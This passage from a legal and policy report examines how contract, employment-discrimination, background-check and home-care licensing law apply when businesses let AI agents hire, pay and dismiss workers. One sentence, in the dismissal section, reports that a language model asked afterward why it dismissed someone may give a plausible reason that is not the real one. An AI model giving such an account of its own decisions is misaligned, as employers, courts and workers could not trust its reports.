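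A business has no matching right when its own agent makes the mistake. The drafters' commentary treats that as a system error and leaves it to the general law, unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure to catch errors. American courts usually release a party from its own one-sided mistake only if the mistake was basic to the deal and the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. Even then, a party that took the risk of the mistake remains bound by the contract. A company that lets an agent send offers without anyone reading them will struggle to argue that it took no such risk.

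UNCITRAL's guide starts from a similar position, that a business bears the risk of what its system produces. Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, makes an exception only if the business could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the business did not expect it. The second condition is harder to meet in practice. A company surprised by its agent's offer may still have to honor it if the person who received it had no reason to suspect that the company did not expect it.

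Both tests depend on what somebody knew, so they are hard to apply when each side uses a program. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software written mainly by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. He had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, for the program to use if the market emptied. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its own programs. The market thinned out, and Quoine's system began forcing some customers to buy ether at the best price available, which was Boonen's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

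A majority of the court held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. No human knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The trades would have been open to challenge if he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and had set it to take advantage. But the trial judge had found that he chose the price to protect his own system. The majority also thought that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of the trades.

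Lord Mance disagreed, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". In his view, the court should ask what a person would have thought on learning what had happened, and any trader would have seen a fundamental error at once. B2C2 had seen it the next morning, when it emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, since nobody else had yet acquired rights in the bitcoin.

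The majority's rule fits AI agents badly. It depends on programs being deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), so that a judge can trace a trade back to the programmer's decision. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and no programmer at Anthropic or OpenAI decided what a particular home care agency should pay an aide. A court that looked only for a programmer's knowledge might find none and enforce almost any mistaken contract. Lord Mance's test avoids this problem and leaves room to protect an outsider who had no reason to suspect a mistake. But its results are less predictable, and traders who have already resold what they bought will prefer the majority's rule.

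Speed makes the problem worse, because when both sides are automated, the chance to intervene may pass before anyone notices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps making deals because it has not yet received notice that its permission has ended. Two agents may also understand the same word differently and so commit their companies to different things. Companies can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance how to reverse such deals. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft standard terms for businesses, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of May 2026. An aide or a client's family is unlikely to have negotiated such terms.

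### The aide's wage and the promised nurse

In the care case, suppose the agent makes two bad promises before the aide starts work. The company has told the agent to pay $22 an hour, but the agent emails the aide an offer of $32, and she taps "accept". It also writes to the client's family that a registered nurse will make the visits, but the company has only aides available.

The aide probably has a contract at $32. She accepted an electronic offer in a way section 14 provides for, and the email counts as the company's own act. The instruction to pay $22 does not help the company, because she never saw it. The company's best argument is mistake, but whether it succeeds depends on what else she had been told. If the advertisement said $22 and nobody discussed pay in the interview, an unexplained increase of almost half should have made her suspicious. If the advertisement gave no figure,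 or she had asked for more money on the phone, $32 would look like the result of a successful negotiation.

Even if the offer binds, the company can limit the cost. Most American jobs are "at will", meaning that either side can end them at any time for any lawful reason. An employer can usually lower the wage for future hours after telling the worker, but not for hours already worked. If the company notices the mistake after three full-time weeks, it has cost $1,200. Over a full year the difference would be $20,800. The company could not correct the wage early if the contract guaranteed it for a fixed period. Section 10 does not help the company, because its own agent made the error, not the aide.

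The promise to send a nurse is harder to undo. The company put its agent in charge of telling families about the service, and a family would ask who will come to the house. A price far below the usual cost of a nurse might have made the family suspicious, but many families don't know what a nurse costs. If the promise became part of the contract, the company breaks the contract when it sends an aide for the first visit. The family could then cancel and claim money back, or hire a nurse elsewhere and claim the extra cost. A court is unlikely to order the company to provide a nurse it doesn't have, and the company may not hold the license it would need to provide one.

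The company might instead point to a written care agreement that the family signed afterward. If the agreement describes the worker as an aide and states that it replaces all earlier promises, the family's contract claim becomes much weaker. They could still argue misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, but would have to explain why they relied on the email after signing a document that contradicted it. Without such a document, the company cannot substitute an aide on its own. It has to tell the family about the mistake and make an offer they are free to refuse, perhaps an aide at a lower price. The family does not accept the change by letting the aide in if nobody has told them that she isn't a nurse.

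A wage limit in the agent's private instructions protects the company only if the agent follows it. Once the agent has made an offer, the company can rely only on limits the other person knew about. The company would therefore be better protected if it printed "$22 an hour" in the job advertisement and named the type of worker in the agreement the family signs.

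## Hiring and dismissal by an agent

In the care case, the company's agent hired the aide after she passed a screening, an interview and a background check. The company has legal duties as an employer at each of those steps, whether a person or a program does the work. Most of these duties protect job applicants, and very few protect the client who has to let the successful applicant into her home.

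### Advertising and screening

An employer's legal duties begin with the job advertisement. US federal law forbids advertisements that express an unjustified preference based on race, sex or age, and the age rules treat phrases such as "recent college graduate" as a preference for young people. An agent that has learned from existing advertisements may well use such a phrase. California, Colorado, Illinois and New York also require many employers to publish a pay range, which in the care case would have been around $22 an hour.

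Federal law recognizes two forms of discrimination that can arise in screening applicants. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of race, sex, age or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a test or rule that looks neutral but excludes one group much more than another. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex among other traits, applies to employers with at least 15 workers. If an employer's practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful practice that excludes fewer people.

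Courts can question a manager about her motives, but an AI agent has none to examine. An agent can also sort people by race or age without receiving either as an input, because a zip code, a college or a graduation year reveals much of the same information. An agent that hires home care aides has an innocent reason to consider zip codes, since an aide who lives near the client is more likely to arrive on time. Illinois forbids employers to use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group, so a company there would want evidence that travel time explains its agent's choices.

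### The four-fifths rule

Since 1978, federal agencies have used a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to detect disparate impact. They compare selection rates, meaning the share of each group that passes a given step in the selection process. The agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose 24 of the 40 applicants in the care case are white and 16 are Black, and the agent gives 6 of its 8 interviews to white applicants and 2 to Black applicants. The selection rate is 6 ÷ 24 = 25% for white applicants and 2 ÷ 16 = 12.5% for Black applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.5, which is below 0.8, so the screening fails the test.

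With numbers this small, the failure proves little. If one more of the eight interviews had gone to a Black applicant, the rates would have been 20.8% and 18.8%, and the screening would have passed with a ratio of 0.9. A random draw of eight names would include two or fewer Black applicants about 29% of the time. But the company may use the same agent for every vacancy. If the agent screened 4,000 people at the actual rates, the gap would be nearly ten standard deviations from what chance would produce, and courts usually begin to doubt that chance explains a gap at two or three.

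A company that finds such a gap can't fix it by moving an interview from a white applicant to a Black one, because choosing by race is also illegal. It has to find the criterion that causes the gap, then justify or replace it. An agent may be easier to correct than a manager here, because the company can change an instruction and rerun the agent on the old applications.

The federal government is abandoning the outcome-based approach. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional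 discrimination, and would presume that background checks and aptitude tests are job-related.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces these laws, plans to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The federal agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the National Law Review noted that no final rule had appeared. The EEOC has also voted to propose ending the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. The law firm Seyfarth notes that employers must still file them until the commission adopts a final rule.

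Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Software should therefore meet the same legal standard as any other screening device, which is that it measures what the job requires. Her argument is particularly strong for AI agents, because courts would have little to examine under a law that punished only intent. In any case, an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue under it.

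### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading case on AI screening depends on disparate impact. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onward and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

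Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination statutes did not cover it. Those statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers give it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The agent in this ruling is the company Workday, so the decision is consistent with the rule that software can't be a legal agent.

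Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. An employer might use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discard everyone over 40, then use an email program to send the rejections, but neither program takes part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin found nothing in the statutes that treats an automated decision differently from a human one.

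She also described a gap that would exist without this kind of liability. Suppose a vendor secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who buy it without knowing this lack the intent to discriminate, so if the law does not reach the vendor, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The surviving federal claims all concern disparate impact, so the case would be seriously weakened if courts adopted the Justice Department's view. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the EEOC had backed Mobley, which it would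 be unlikely to do today.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants aged 40 and over since September 2020. She reasoned that these applicants share one central question, whether Workday's recommendations disadvantage older people, even if some employers rely on the recommendations more than others. The standard at this stage is low, and Workday could ask her to reconsider after the parties exchanged evidence. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday told the court that its system had handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period the order covers.

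The plaintiffs have since won several procedural rulings. In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts covering other parts of the country have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let claims under California law proceed, including those of applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under California law, the vendor answers directly for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

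More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break it up and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says recruiters make the decisions and there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs report the same results for the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and for nearly 500 that had not.

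That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit after repeated rejections will report rejections from both groups of employers, whatever the software did. Workday's better argument is that the records contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age and nobody can calculate a selection rate. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

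An agent that screens, interviews and hires does much more of an employer's job than the tools in *Mobley*, so the company that sells it would struggle to argue that it only supplies a tool, as a spreadsheet maker does. The position of the firm that supplies the underlying model is less clear, because its model may do the evaluating but the firm may never have agreed to do anyone's hiring. The employer remains liable either way. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims since October 2026.

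### When an applicant must know that the interviewer is an AI

Luna, the agent at Andon Market, did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. No general US federal law requires an employer to disclose that an interviewer is an AI. Federal telephone rules restrict calls that use an artificial voice, and regulators decided in 2024 that this includes AI voices. But an applicant who gives a phone number on an application has probably consented to the call, and the rules require the caller to identify the business, but not to say that the voice is AI.

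State and city rules fill part of the gap. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use an automated tool and which qualifications it will assess. The employer can put the notice in the job advertisement, but an agent that hires the day after advertising would break the rule. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, discipline or dismissal, although the notice clause mentions only employees. An older Illinois law requires notice, an explanation and consent before an employer uses AI to analyze a recorded video interview. By its wording, it would not cover the phone interviews in the care case.

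The European Union has the clearest rule. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required developers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the conversation. The only general exception is for cases where this is already obvious, which would rarely include a convincing voice on the telephone.

Disclosure also helps disabled applicants know when to ask for adjustments. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments to the hiring process, such as a written interview for someone whose speech the software misunderstands. An applicant who thinks she is talking to a person has no reason to ask for such an adjustment, and may never learn why she scored badly.

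### The background check

When an employer buys a background report from an outside company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies, even if the report has nothing to do with credit. Before ordering the report, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer must send her a copy and a summary of her rights. The Act sets no waiting period, but employers commonly give applicants about five business days to respond.

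If the employer then rejects her, it must send a second notice naming the company that supplied the report, stating that this company did not make the decision, and explaining that she can request a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. The reporting company generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

An agent can send all these documents, and the Act does not require a person to read the report. The main risk is that the agent will act too quickly. Withdrawing an offer a minute after receiving a bad report breaks the law, even if the report is accurate. The company therefore needs to build in a delay that the agent can't skip.

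These protections would have worked well against the opposite of the mistake in the care case. If the other woman with the same name had applied, and her report had wrongly shown the aide's record of abuse, she would have received a copy before losing the job, seen that the record was not hers, and disputed it. The aide, however, gets somebody else's clean report. The agent is not rejecting her, so it has no duty to send her a copy, and she would have little reason to correct it if it did. The Act also requires reporting companies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, but in an ordinary hire nobody checks whether a clean report is accurate.

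A lawsuit in California may extend the Act to AI scores. The plaintiffs claim that Eightfold AI, a company that ranks job candidates, compiled reports on them without their knowledge or consent. According to HR Dive, they also allege that it used unverified information from third parties to rank people by "likelihood of success". If such a ranking counts as a background report, an employer that rejects someone because of it would have to give that person the same notices and a chance to correct it. An employer's own web search probably falls outside the Act, which concerns reports from outside companies. That distinction will be hard to apply when a vendor runs the agent that searches.

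Rejecting applicants because of a criminal record may also be discriminatory, because arrest and conviction rates differ between racial groups. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on the use of criminal records in hiring (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The guidance had advised employers to consider the offense, the time since it happened and the nature of the job. An agent told to "reject anyone with a record" would ignore all three factors. The vote does not change Title VII, so the company could still face a private lawsuit over such an instruction.

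### Who the employer is

An agent can choose an aide, set her shifts and send her wages, but it cannot be her employer. US wage law places duties on a "person", a term that covers individuals and organizations. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that expressly deny AI legal personhood (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). If the aide is not paid, she has a claim against the company in whose name the agent hired her.

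The company owes a worker for all the work it asks for or knowingly allows. If the agent texts her at 9 p.m. to ask whether she can stay another hour, and she stays, the company has to pay for the hour even if no manager knew. It can't avoid this duty by having the agent call her an independent contractor. Courts look at how the company and the worker actually deal with each other, and an agent that sets her hours, sends her instructions and tracks her visits gives the company a great deal of control.

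A second company can sometimes share an employer's duties. To decide whether it does, courts ask who hires and fires, controls the schedule, sets the pay and keeps the records. A vendor's agent may perform all four tasks, but the vendor's customer normally sets the policy and supplies the money. A vendor therefore seems less exposed to wage claims than to discrimination claims. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin left open whether Workday was also an "indirect employer", meaning a business that interferes with someone's job at another company.

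A federal requirement makes it difficult to hire anyone in the United States without human help. Within three business days of a new worker's first day, someone acting for the employer must examine documents showing her identity and right to work, then sign a form stating, under penalty of perjury, that they appear genuine. Software can't legally sign that statement. No employee of the care company met the aide, so suppose the company paid an outside contractor to examine her documents and sign the form. The contractor would have seen her full name and date of birth, and comparing them with the background report might have exposed the mix-up. But nobody had given the contractor the report, and by the third day the aide could already have been working in the client's home.

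### Dismissal

Because most American jobs are at will, an employer can generally let an agent dismiss someone without a human decision, a warning or a stated reason. The employer still cannot dismiss someone for an illegal reason, and an agent may do so without recognizing that the reason is illegal. Suppose an agent is instructed to dismiss anyone who misses three shifts, and it dismisses the aide for missing four during medical leave that the law protects. The company has probably broken the law, even though the agent applied the rule correctly. According to Maatman and colleagues, the *Mobley* plaintiffs make a related allegation about hiring, that screening tools can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave, from a person's work history.

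The company may also find it hard to explain the decision afterward. An employer that gives one reason in the dismissal letter and another in court invites suspicion that both are false. If a language model is asked in March why it dismissed someone in January, it will produce a plausible reason that may not be the real one. The company would do better to rely on what the agent recorded at the time.

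Software can easily handle some of an employer's duties at the end of a job. California, for example, requires an employer who dismisses someone to immediately pay all wages owed, with a penalty of up to 30 days' pay for a willful delay. An agent connected to the payroll could make this payment on time more reliably than many managers.

### Which rules require a human

The main rules on automated employment decisions differ most in what they require a person to do.

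| Rule | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Notice only, with a yearly bias audit |
| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | No human decision or appeal; employers must keep records for four years |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | Notice only |
| California privacy regulations | January 2027 | Notice and a right to opt out; a human appeal can replace the opt-out |
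| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Notice, then a human on appeal |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | May 2018 | A human decision, or a human on appeal where an exception applies |
| EU, Platform Work Directive | National laws due December 2, 2026 | A human decision to suspend or terminate; human review of other important decisions |
| EU, AI Act rules for hiring tools | December 2027 | Human oversight, notice and an explanation, but no human decision in each case |

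New York City's law relies on disclosure. An independent auditor calculates selection rates by race and sex, much as in the four-fifths test, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no pass mark. A candidate may ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Mills reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

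California has two sets of rules. Its civil rights regulations apply ordinary discrimination law to automated systems and make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant in a lawsuit, so companies have a reason to keep calculating selection rates whatever happens to the federal guidelines. Its privacy regulations apply only to larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $27 million, so many home care agencies are exempt. Under these rules, an employer does not have to offer an opt-out from automated hiring if it has made sure that the tool works for that purpose and does not discriminate. But for dismissals, it must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision.

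In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one before the original took effect. The 2024 law, which the state had postponed to June 30, 2026, would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems, HR Dive reported in March. The new law drops that general duty. It lets a rejected applicant learn the reasons, correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

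Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a job can be such a decision. An employer may still automate it if that is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Consent is a doubtful basis in hiring because few applicants feel free to refuse.

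A company can't satisfy Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's dismissal of several drivers for alleged fraud and was not persuaded that the staff's involvement had been much more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's highest court held in a credit-scoring case that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. In the EU, a recruitment agent like Cera's Ami, which rates applicants before any human sees them, would raise the question of whether its rating is such a decision. Britain, where Cera operates, relaxed its own version of the rule in 2025.

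The Platform Work Directive has the firmest requirement: a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account. Workers can also ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The directive applies only to digital labor platforms, which organize people's work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. It would cover many apps that send self-employed carers to clients, but it may not cover a traditional agency that uses an AI agent in its back office.

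The AI Act classifies systems for recruiting, selecting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers as high-risk. The resulting duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. Employers will then have to tell applicants and workers that they use such a system, and anyone seriously affected by its output can ask for an explanation. The Act also requires human oversight of the system, which is different from a human decision about each applicant.

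None of the American rules in the table would have required anyone to look at the aide before she started work. Illinois and New York City would have required the company to give her a notice, but this would not have told the company anything about her. Colorado offers an appeal only to people an employer has turned down. Article 22 might have put a manager in charge of the decision, who would have had a real chance to notice the wrong report. But a manager worried about discrimination claims would naturally spend her time on the 39 applicants the agent wanted to reject.

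## Sending a hired caregiver into someone's home

Employment law gives little protection to the client, who has to rely on licensing rules, abuse registries and negligence law. These matter more in home care than in most work because a company has few ways to notice a bad hire after the caregiver starts.

### Why home care is a hard case

An unreliable worker at Andon Market made the shop open late, but a home care aide can do more serious harm. Aides lift people out of bed, bathe them, help them eat, and often have a key to the house. Even an honest aide can injure a client if the two are badly matched, for example if the client needs a hoist and the aide has never used one. Honor, a large home care network, uses AI to match workers with clients by availability, skills and preferences. It reports higher client satisfaction, but the National Council on Aging notes that no independent study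 has confirmed this.

The client may also be unable or unwilling to complain. A person with dementia may forget an injury or fail to convince anyone that it happened. Others may keep quiet because they depend on the aide to get out of bed. Usually no colleague or manager is in the house, and few people want a camera in the bathroom.

The company's own records show little of what happens in a client's home. Medicaid, the public program that pays for much American home care, requires an electronic record of each personal care visit, listing the service, client, aide, date, place, and start and end times. A visit in which the aide hit the client would produce the same record as one in which she made lunch, and an agent that managed aides through such records would count both as successes. The company therefore has to rely mainly on checks made before the first visit to protect clients.

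### Licenses, registries and training

Companies that provide nursing at home and bill Medicare, the federal health program for older people, must meet federal standards. States decide what to require of companies that only help with washing, dressing and meals, and some, such as Michigan, have long required no license.

California licenses the companies and registers their aides. Before an agency's aide can work with a client, she must give her fingerprints, which the state compares with state and FBI criminal records. An AI agent can book the appointment and look up the result, but the aide has to attend in person. The fingerprint check would probably have prevented the mistake in the care case, because two women with the same name have different fingerprints. Florida also takes fingerprints, along with a photograph that later employers can compare with the person in front of them.

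Texas relies more on searches by the agency itself. Before hiring an aide, an agency must check her criminal history and search the state's Employee Misconduct Registry, which lists care workers whom the state has found to have abused, neglected or exploited a client. Licensed agencies may not employ anyone on the registry. Much abuse never leads to a conviction, so the registry can reveal abuse that even a perfect criminal check would miss. Software can run both searches, but a search by name alone can go wrong in the same way as the aide's background report.

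Texas requires each agency to appoint a human administrator, and an alternate, to take responsibility for its operations. The administrator does not have to approve each hire, so an agency could meet this requirement and still let an AI agent choose every aide.

The federal government keeps a list of people and companies excluded from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programs. A conviction for abusing or neglecting a patient puts someone on it for at least five years. The programs will not pay for an excluded aide's work, and an agency that should have known about the exclusion can face penalties. On the government's website, a user searches by name, then enters a Social Security number to confirm whether a match is the same person. The downloadable version, which may be easier to connect to an AI agent, omits those numbers. No rule requires a human to run the search, and a company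 that accepts only private payment has no duty to run it.

Training rules vary just as widely. Medicare requires its home health aides to have at least 75 hours of training, including 16 hours of supervised practice. California requires only 5 hours before an agency's aide first works with a client, and software could teach much of that. Medicare also requires a registered nurse or another qualified professional to visit and assess the aide's work at least every 14 days if the patient is receiving skilled care. The company in the care case provides no nursing, so nobody has to make that visit.

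Supervision also includes responding to complaints. California requires care workers, and the administrators and employees of care agencies, to report suspected abuse of an older person. If a client tells the scheduling agent on the phone that the aide hit her, and no employee hears the call, it is unclear whether anyone has the knowledge that triggers the duty to report. A careful company would have the agent pass every such call to a person immediately.

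England relies much more on a named individual. A company that provides personal care must register with the Care Quality Commission, the national regulator, and normally needs a registered manager whom the commission has judged fit for the role. The manager shares legal responsibility for the service, and the commission can prosecute her personally for some failures. The company must also hold information about each care worker, including proof of identity with a recent photograph, a full employment history, and satisfactory evidence of her conduct in earlier care jobs, which two unanswered phone calls would not provide.

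An English company can still use an agent to recruit under these rules, as Cera does. But if the agent sent the wrong person to a client, an inspector would know which manager to question.

### Delaware's House Bill 191

The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026), which became law on April 23, bars any nonhuman entity, "including an agent powered by artificial intelligence", from being licensed as a nurse, physician or physician assistant and from using titles such as "nurse", "RN" and "doctor". The sponsor, Representative Cindy Romer, said the bill would ensure that patients know "who is providing their care and who is accountable", according to the Cape Gazette's *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House* (2026).

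A voice agent that told a client's son it was the nurse on call would break this law. But the ban applies to the nonhuman entity itself, so regulators would presumably have to act against the company that deployed it.

Delaware's law prevents an AI agent from being the nurse who visits a client. It does not mention home care aides or agencies, so it does not stop an AI agent from choosing a client's aide. The law may have more effect when combined with other rules. When a regulation assigns a task to a registered nurse, as Medicare's supervision rule often does, the Delaware law makes clear that a human must do it. But none of these rules makes choosing an aide a nurse's task.

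Other states are passing similar laws. The American College of Radiology reports that Oregon has barred nonhuman entities from using certain nursing titles and that Washington's legislature has approved a bill allowing only a "human person" to practice as a nurse.

### Agencies, registries and marketplaces

A business's duties to the client also depend on its relationship with the aide. An agency, like the company in the care case, employs the aide. It chooses, pays, schedules and supervises her, and it owes the client reasonable care in doing so.

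A registry refers an aide who works for herself or for the family. Florida licenses these registries, and the aides they refer must pass the state's background screening. But under the statute, a registry has no obligation to monitor, supervise, manage or train them. If it learns of a problem with an aide's credentials, it must stop referring her and advise the client to end her contract. The family may become her legal employer without realizing it, and would then have to pay payroll taxes and have its own duty to choose carefully. Similarly, in England, an agency that only introduces a carer generally does not need to register with the commission.

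Online marketplaces list aides and let families contact them. Care.com, the best-known American example, also runs a backup care service with different standards from its marketplace. According to the company's *Our Commitment to Safety*, aides in the backup service need at least two professional references and a competency evaluation, while caregivers who join the marketplace go through a background check.

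A caregiver registry that uses an AI agent to manage its aides could become their employer without intending to. In a ruling published by FindLaw, a court applying California law held that a pet sitter on the website Rover was an independent contractor. She had decided which services to offer, what to charge and which bookings to accept, so Rover resembled an online marketplace. If a registry's agent set an aide's rate at $22, assigned her visits and corrected her work by text message, the same reasoning would suggest that she was an employee. Supervising hundreds of aides this closely used to require a large staff, but an agent could now do it.

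### Care.com's record on vetting

For years, Care.com left most of the vetting to families. The Wall Street Journal's 2019 investigation, *Care.com Puts Onus on Families to Check Caregivers' Backgrounds*, reported that the company's "preliminary screening" was not a full background check. The company sold further checks for $59 to $300. Over six years, the newspaper found about nine caregivers with police records who were later accused of crimes against customers' children or elderly relatives. The count includes only cases that reached the police, the courts or the local press, though it is small for such a large website.

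Some of the further checks that customers paid for were allegedly incomplete. Insurance Journal (2014) reported a lawsuit by a Wisconsin couple whose baby had died and whose babysitter faced a murder charge. The couple said their paid check missed the babysitter's two drunken-driving citations. In Massachusetts, the attorney general obtained more than $480,000 from Care.com over paid checks that allegedly did not always cover district court records, according to Legal Newsline's *Care.com to pay $480,000 after allegedly misleading families about background checks*.

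The Marin County District Attorney (2020) and her San Francisco counterpart then secured a $1 million settlement over background checks and automatic renewals. Good Jobs First's *Violation Tracker Individual Record* shows that $300,000 of this was for customers who had bought the more expensive checks. HomeAdvisor, a website for finding home repair contractors, also agreed to pay $6.82 million over similar claims (the San Francisco District Attorney's *District Attorney Brooke Jenkins Announces a $6.82 Million Settlement*).

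Care.com reached an $8.5 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2024. The FTC (2024) alleged that the company exaggerated the number of jobs and the pay on its site, and made subscriptions hard to cancel. The case did not concern vetting. One advertisement offered childcare jobs "from $18/hr" while the company's website put average babysitting pay between $13 and $14.25. Many of the people misled were caregivers looking for work. The FTC (2025) later sent refunds to 194,207 people.

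Care.com announced stronger screening in *Care.com Enhances Its Caregiver Screening with in-Depth Background Checks* (2019), and it now checks every individual caregiver whom families can hire on the site. According to its safety page, *Care.com Background Check*, the company's vendor uses a Social Security number to find a caregiver's past addresses and other names, but this is "not confirmation of an individual's identity". The vendor includes those other names in its database and sex offender searches but not in its county and federal court searches, so a conviction under a former surname may not appear. It also checks possible database matches against the original court records, which protects caregivers from being linked to a stranger's convictions but doesn't catch convictions that the search missed.

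### Section 230 and companies that match people

Marketplaces have another defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law. Under it, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a caregiver lies in her profile, the family usually cannot sue the website for publishing the lie. It is less clear whether the website keeps this protection when it actively matches the caregiver with the family.

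The federal appeals court for the western states applied Section 230 broadly in *Doe v. Grindr Inc*, a 2025 decision about a dating app. A 15-year-old boy had signed up claiming to be an adult, and the app matched him, partly by location, with four men who he says raped him. Three of them later received criminal sentences. The court held that Section 230 barred his state law claims because the matching feature helped users communicate and preventing such matches would have required Grindr to monitor what users posted. It also held that Grindr's statement about a "safe and secure environment" was too general to enforce as a promise.

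In 2022 a federal court in Oregon was less protective of platforms, allowing a claim that the chat site Omegle was defective because it paired an 11-year-old girl with a man in his late thirties. The court reasoned that Omegle could change its design and warnings without altering anything its users wrote. Goldman objected in *Omegle Denied Section 230 Dismissal* that separating adults from children would require age checks, which would be costly and put privacy at risk. The Grindr decision comes from a higher court that covers Oregon, so a claim based only on the matching now looks weak there.

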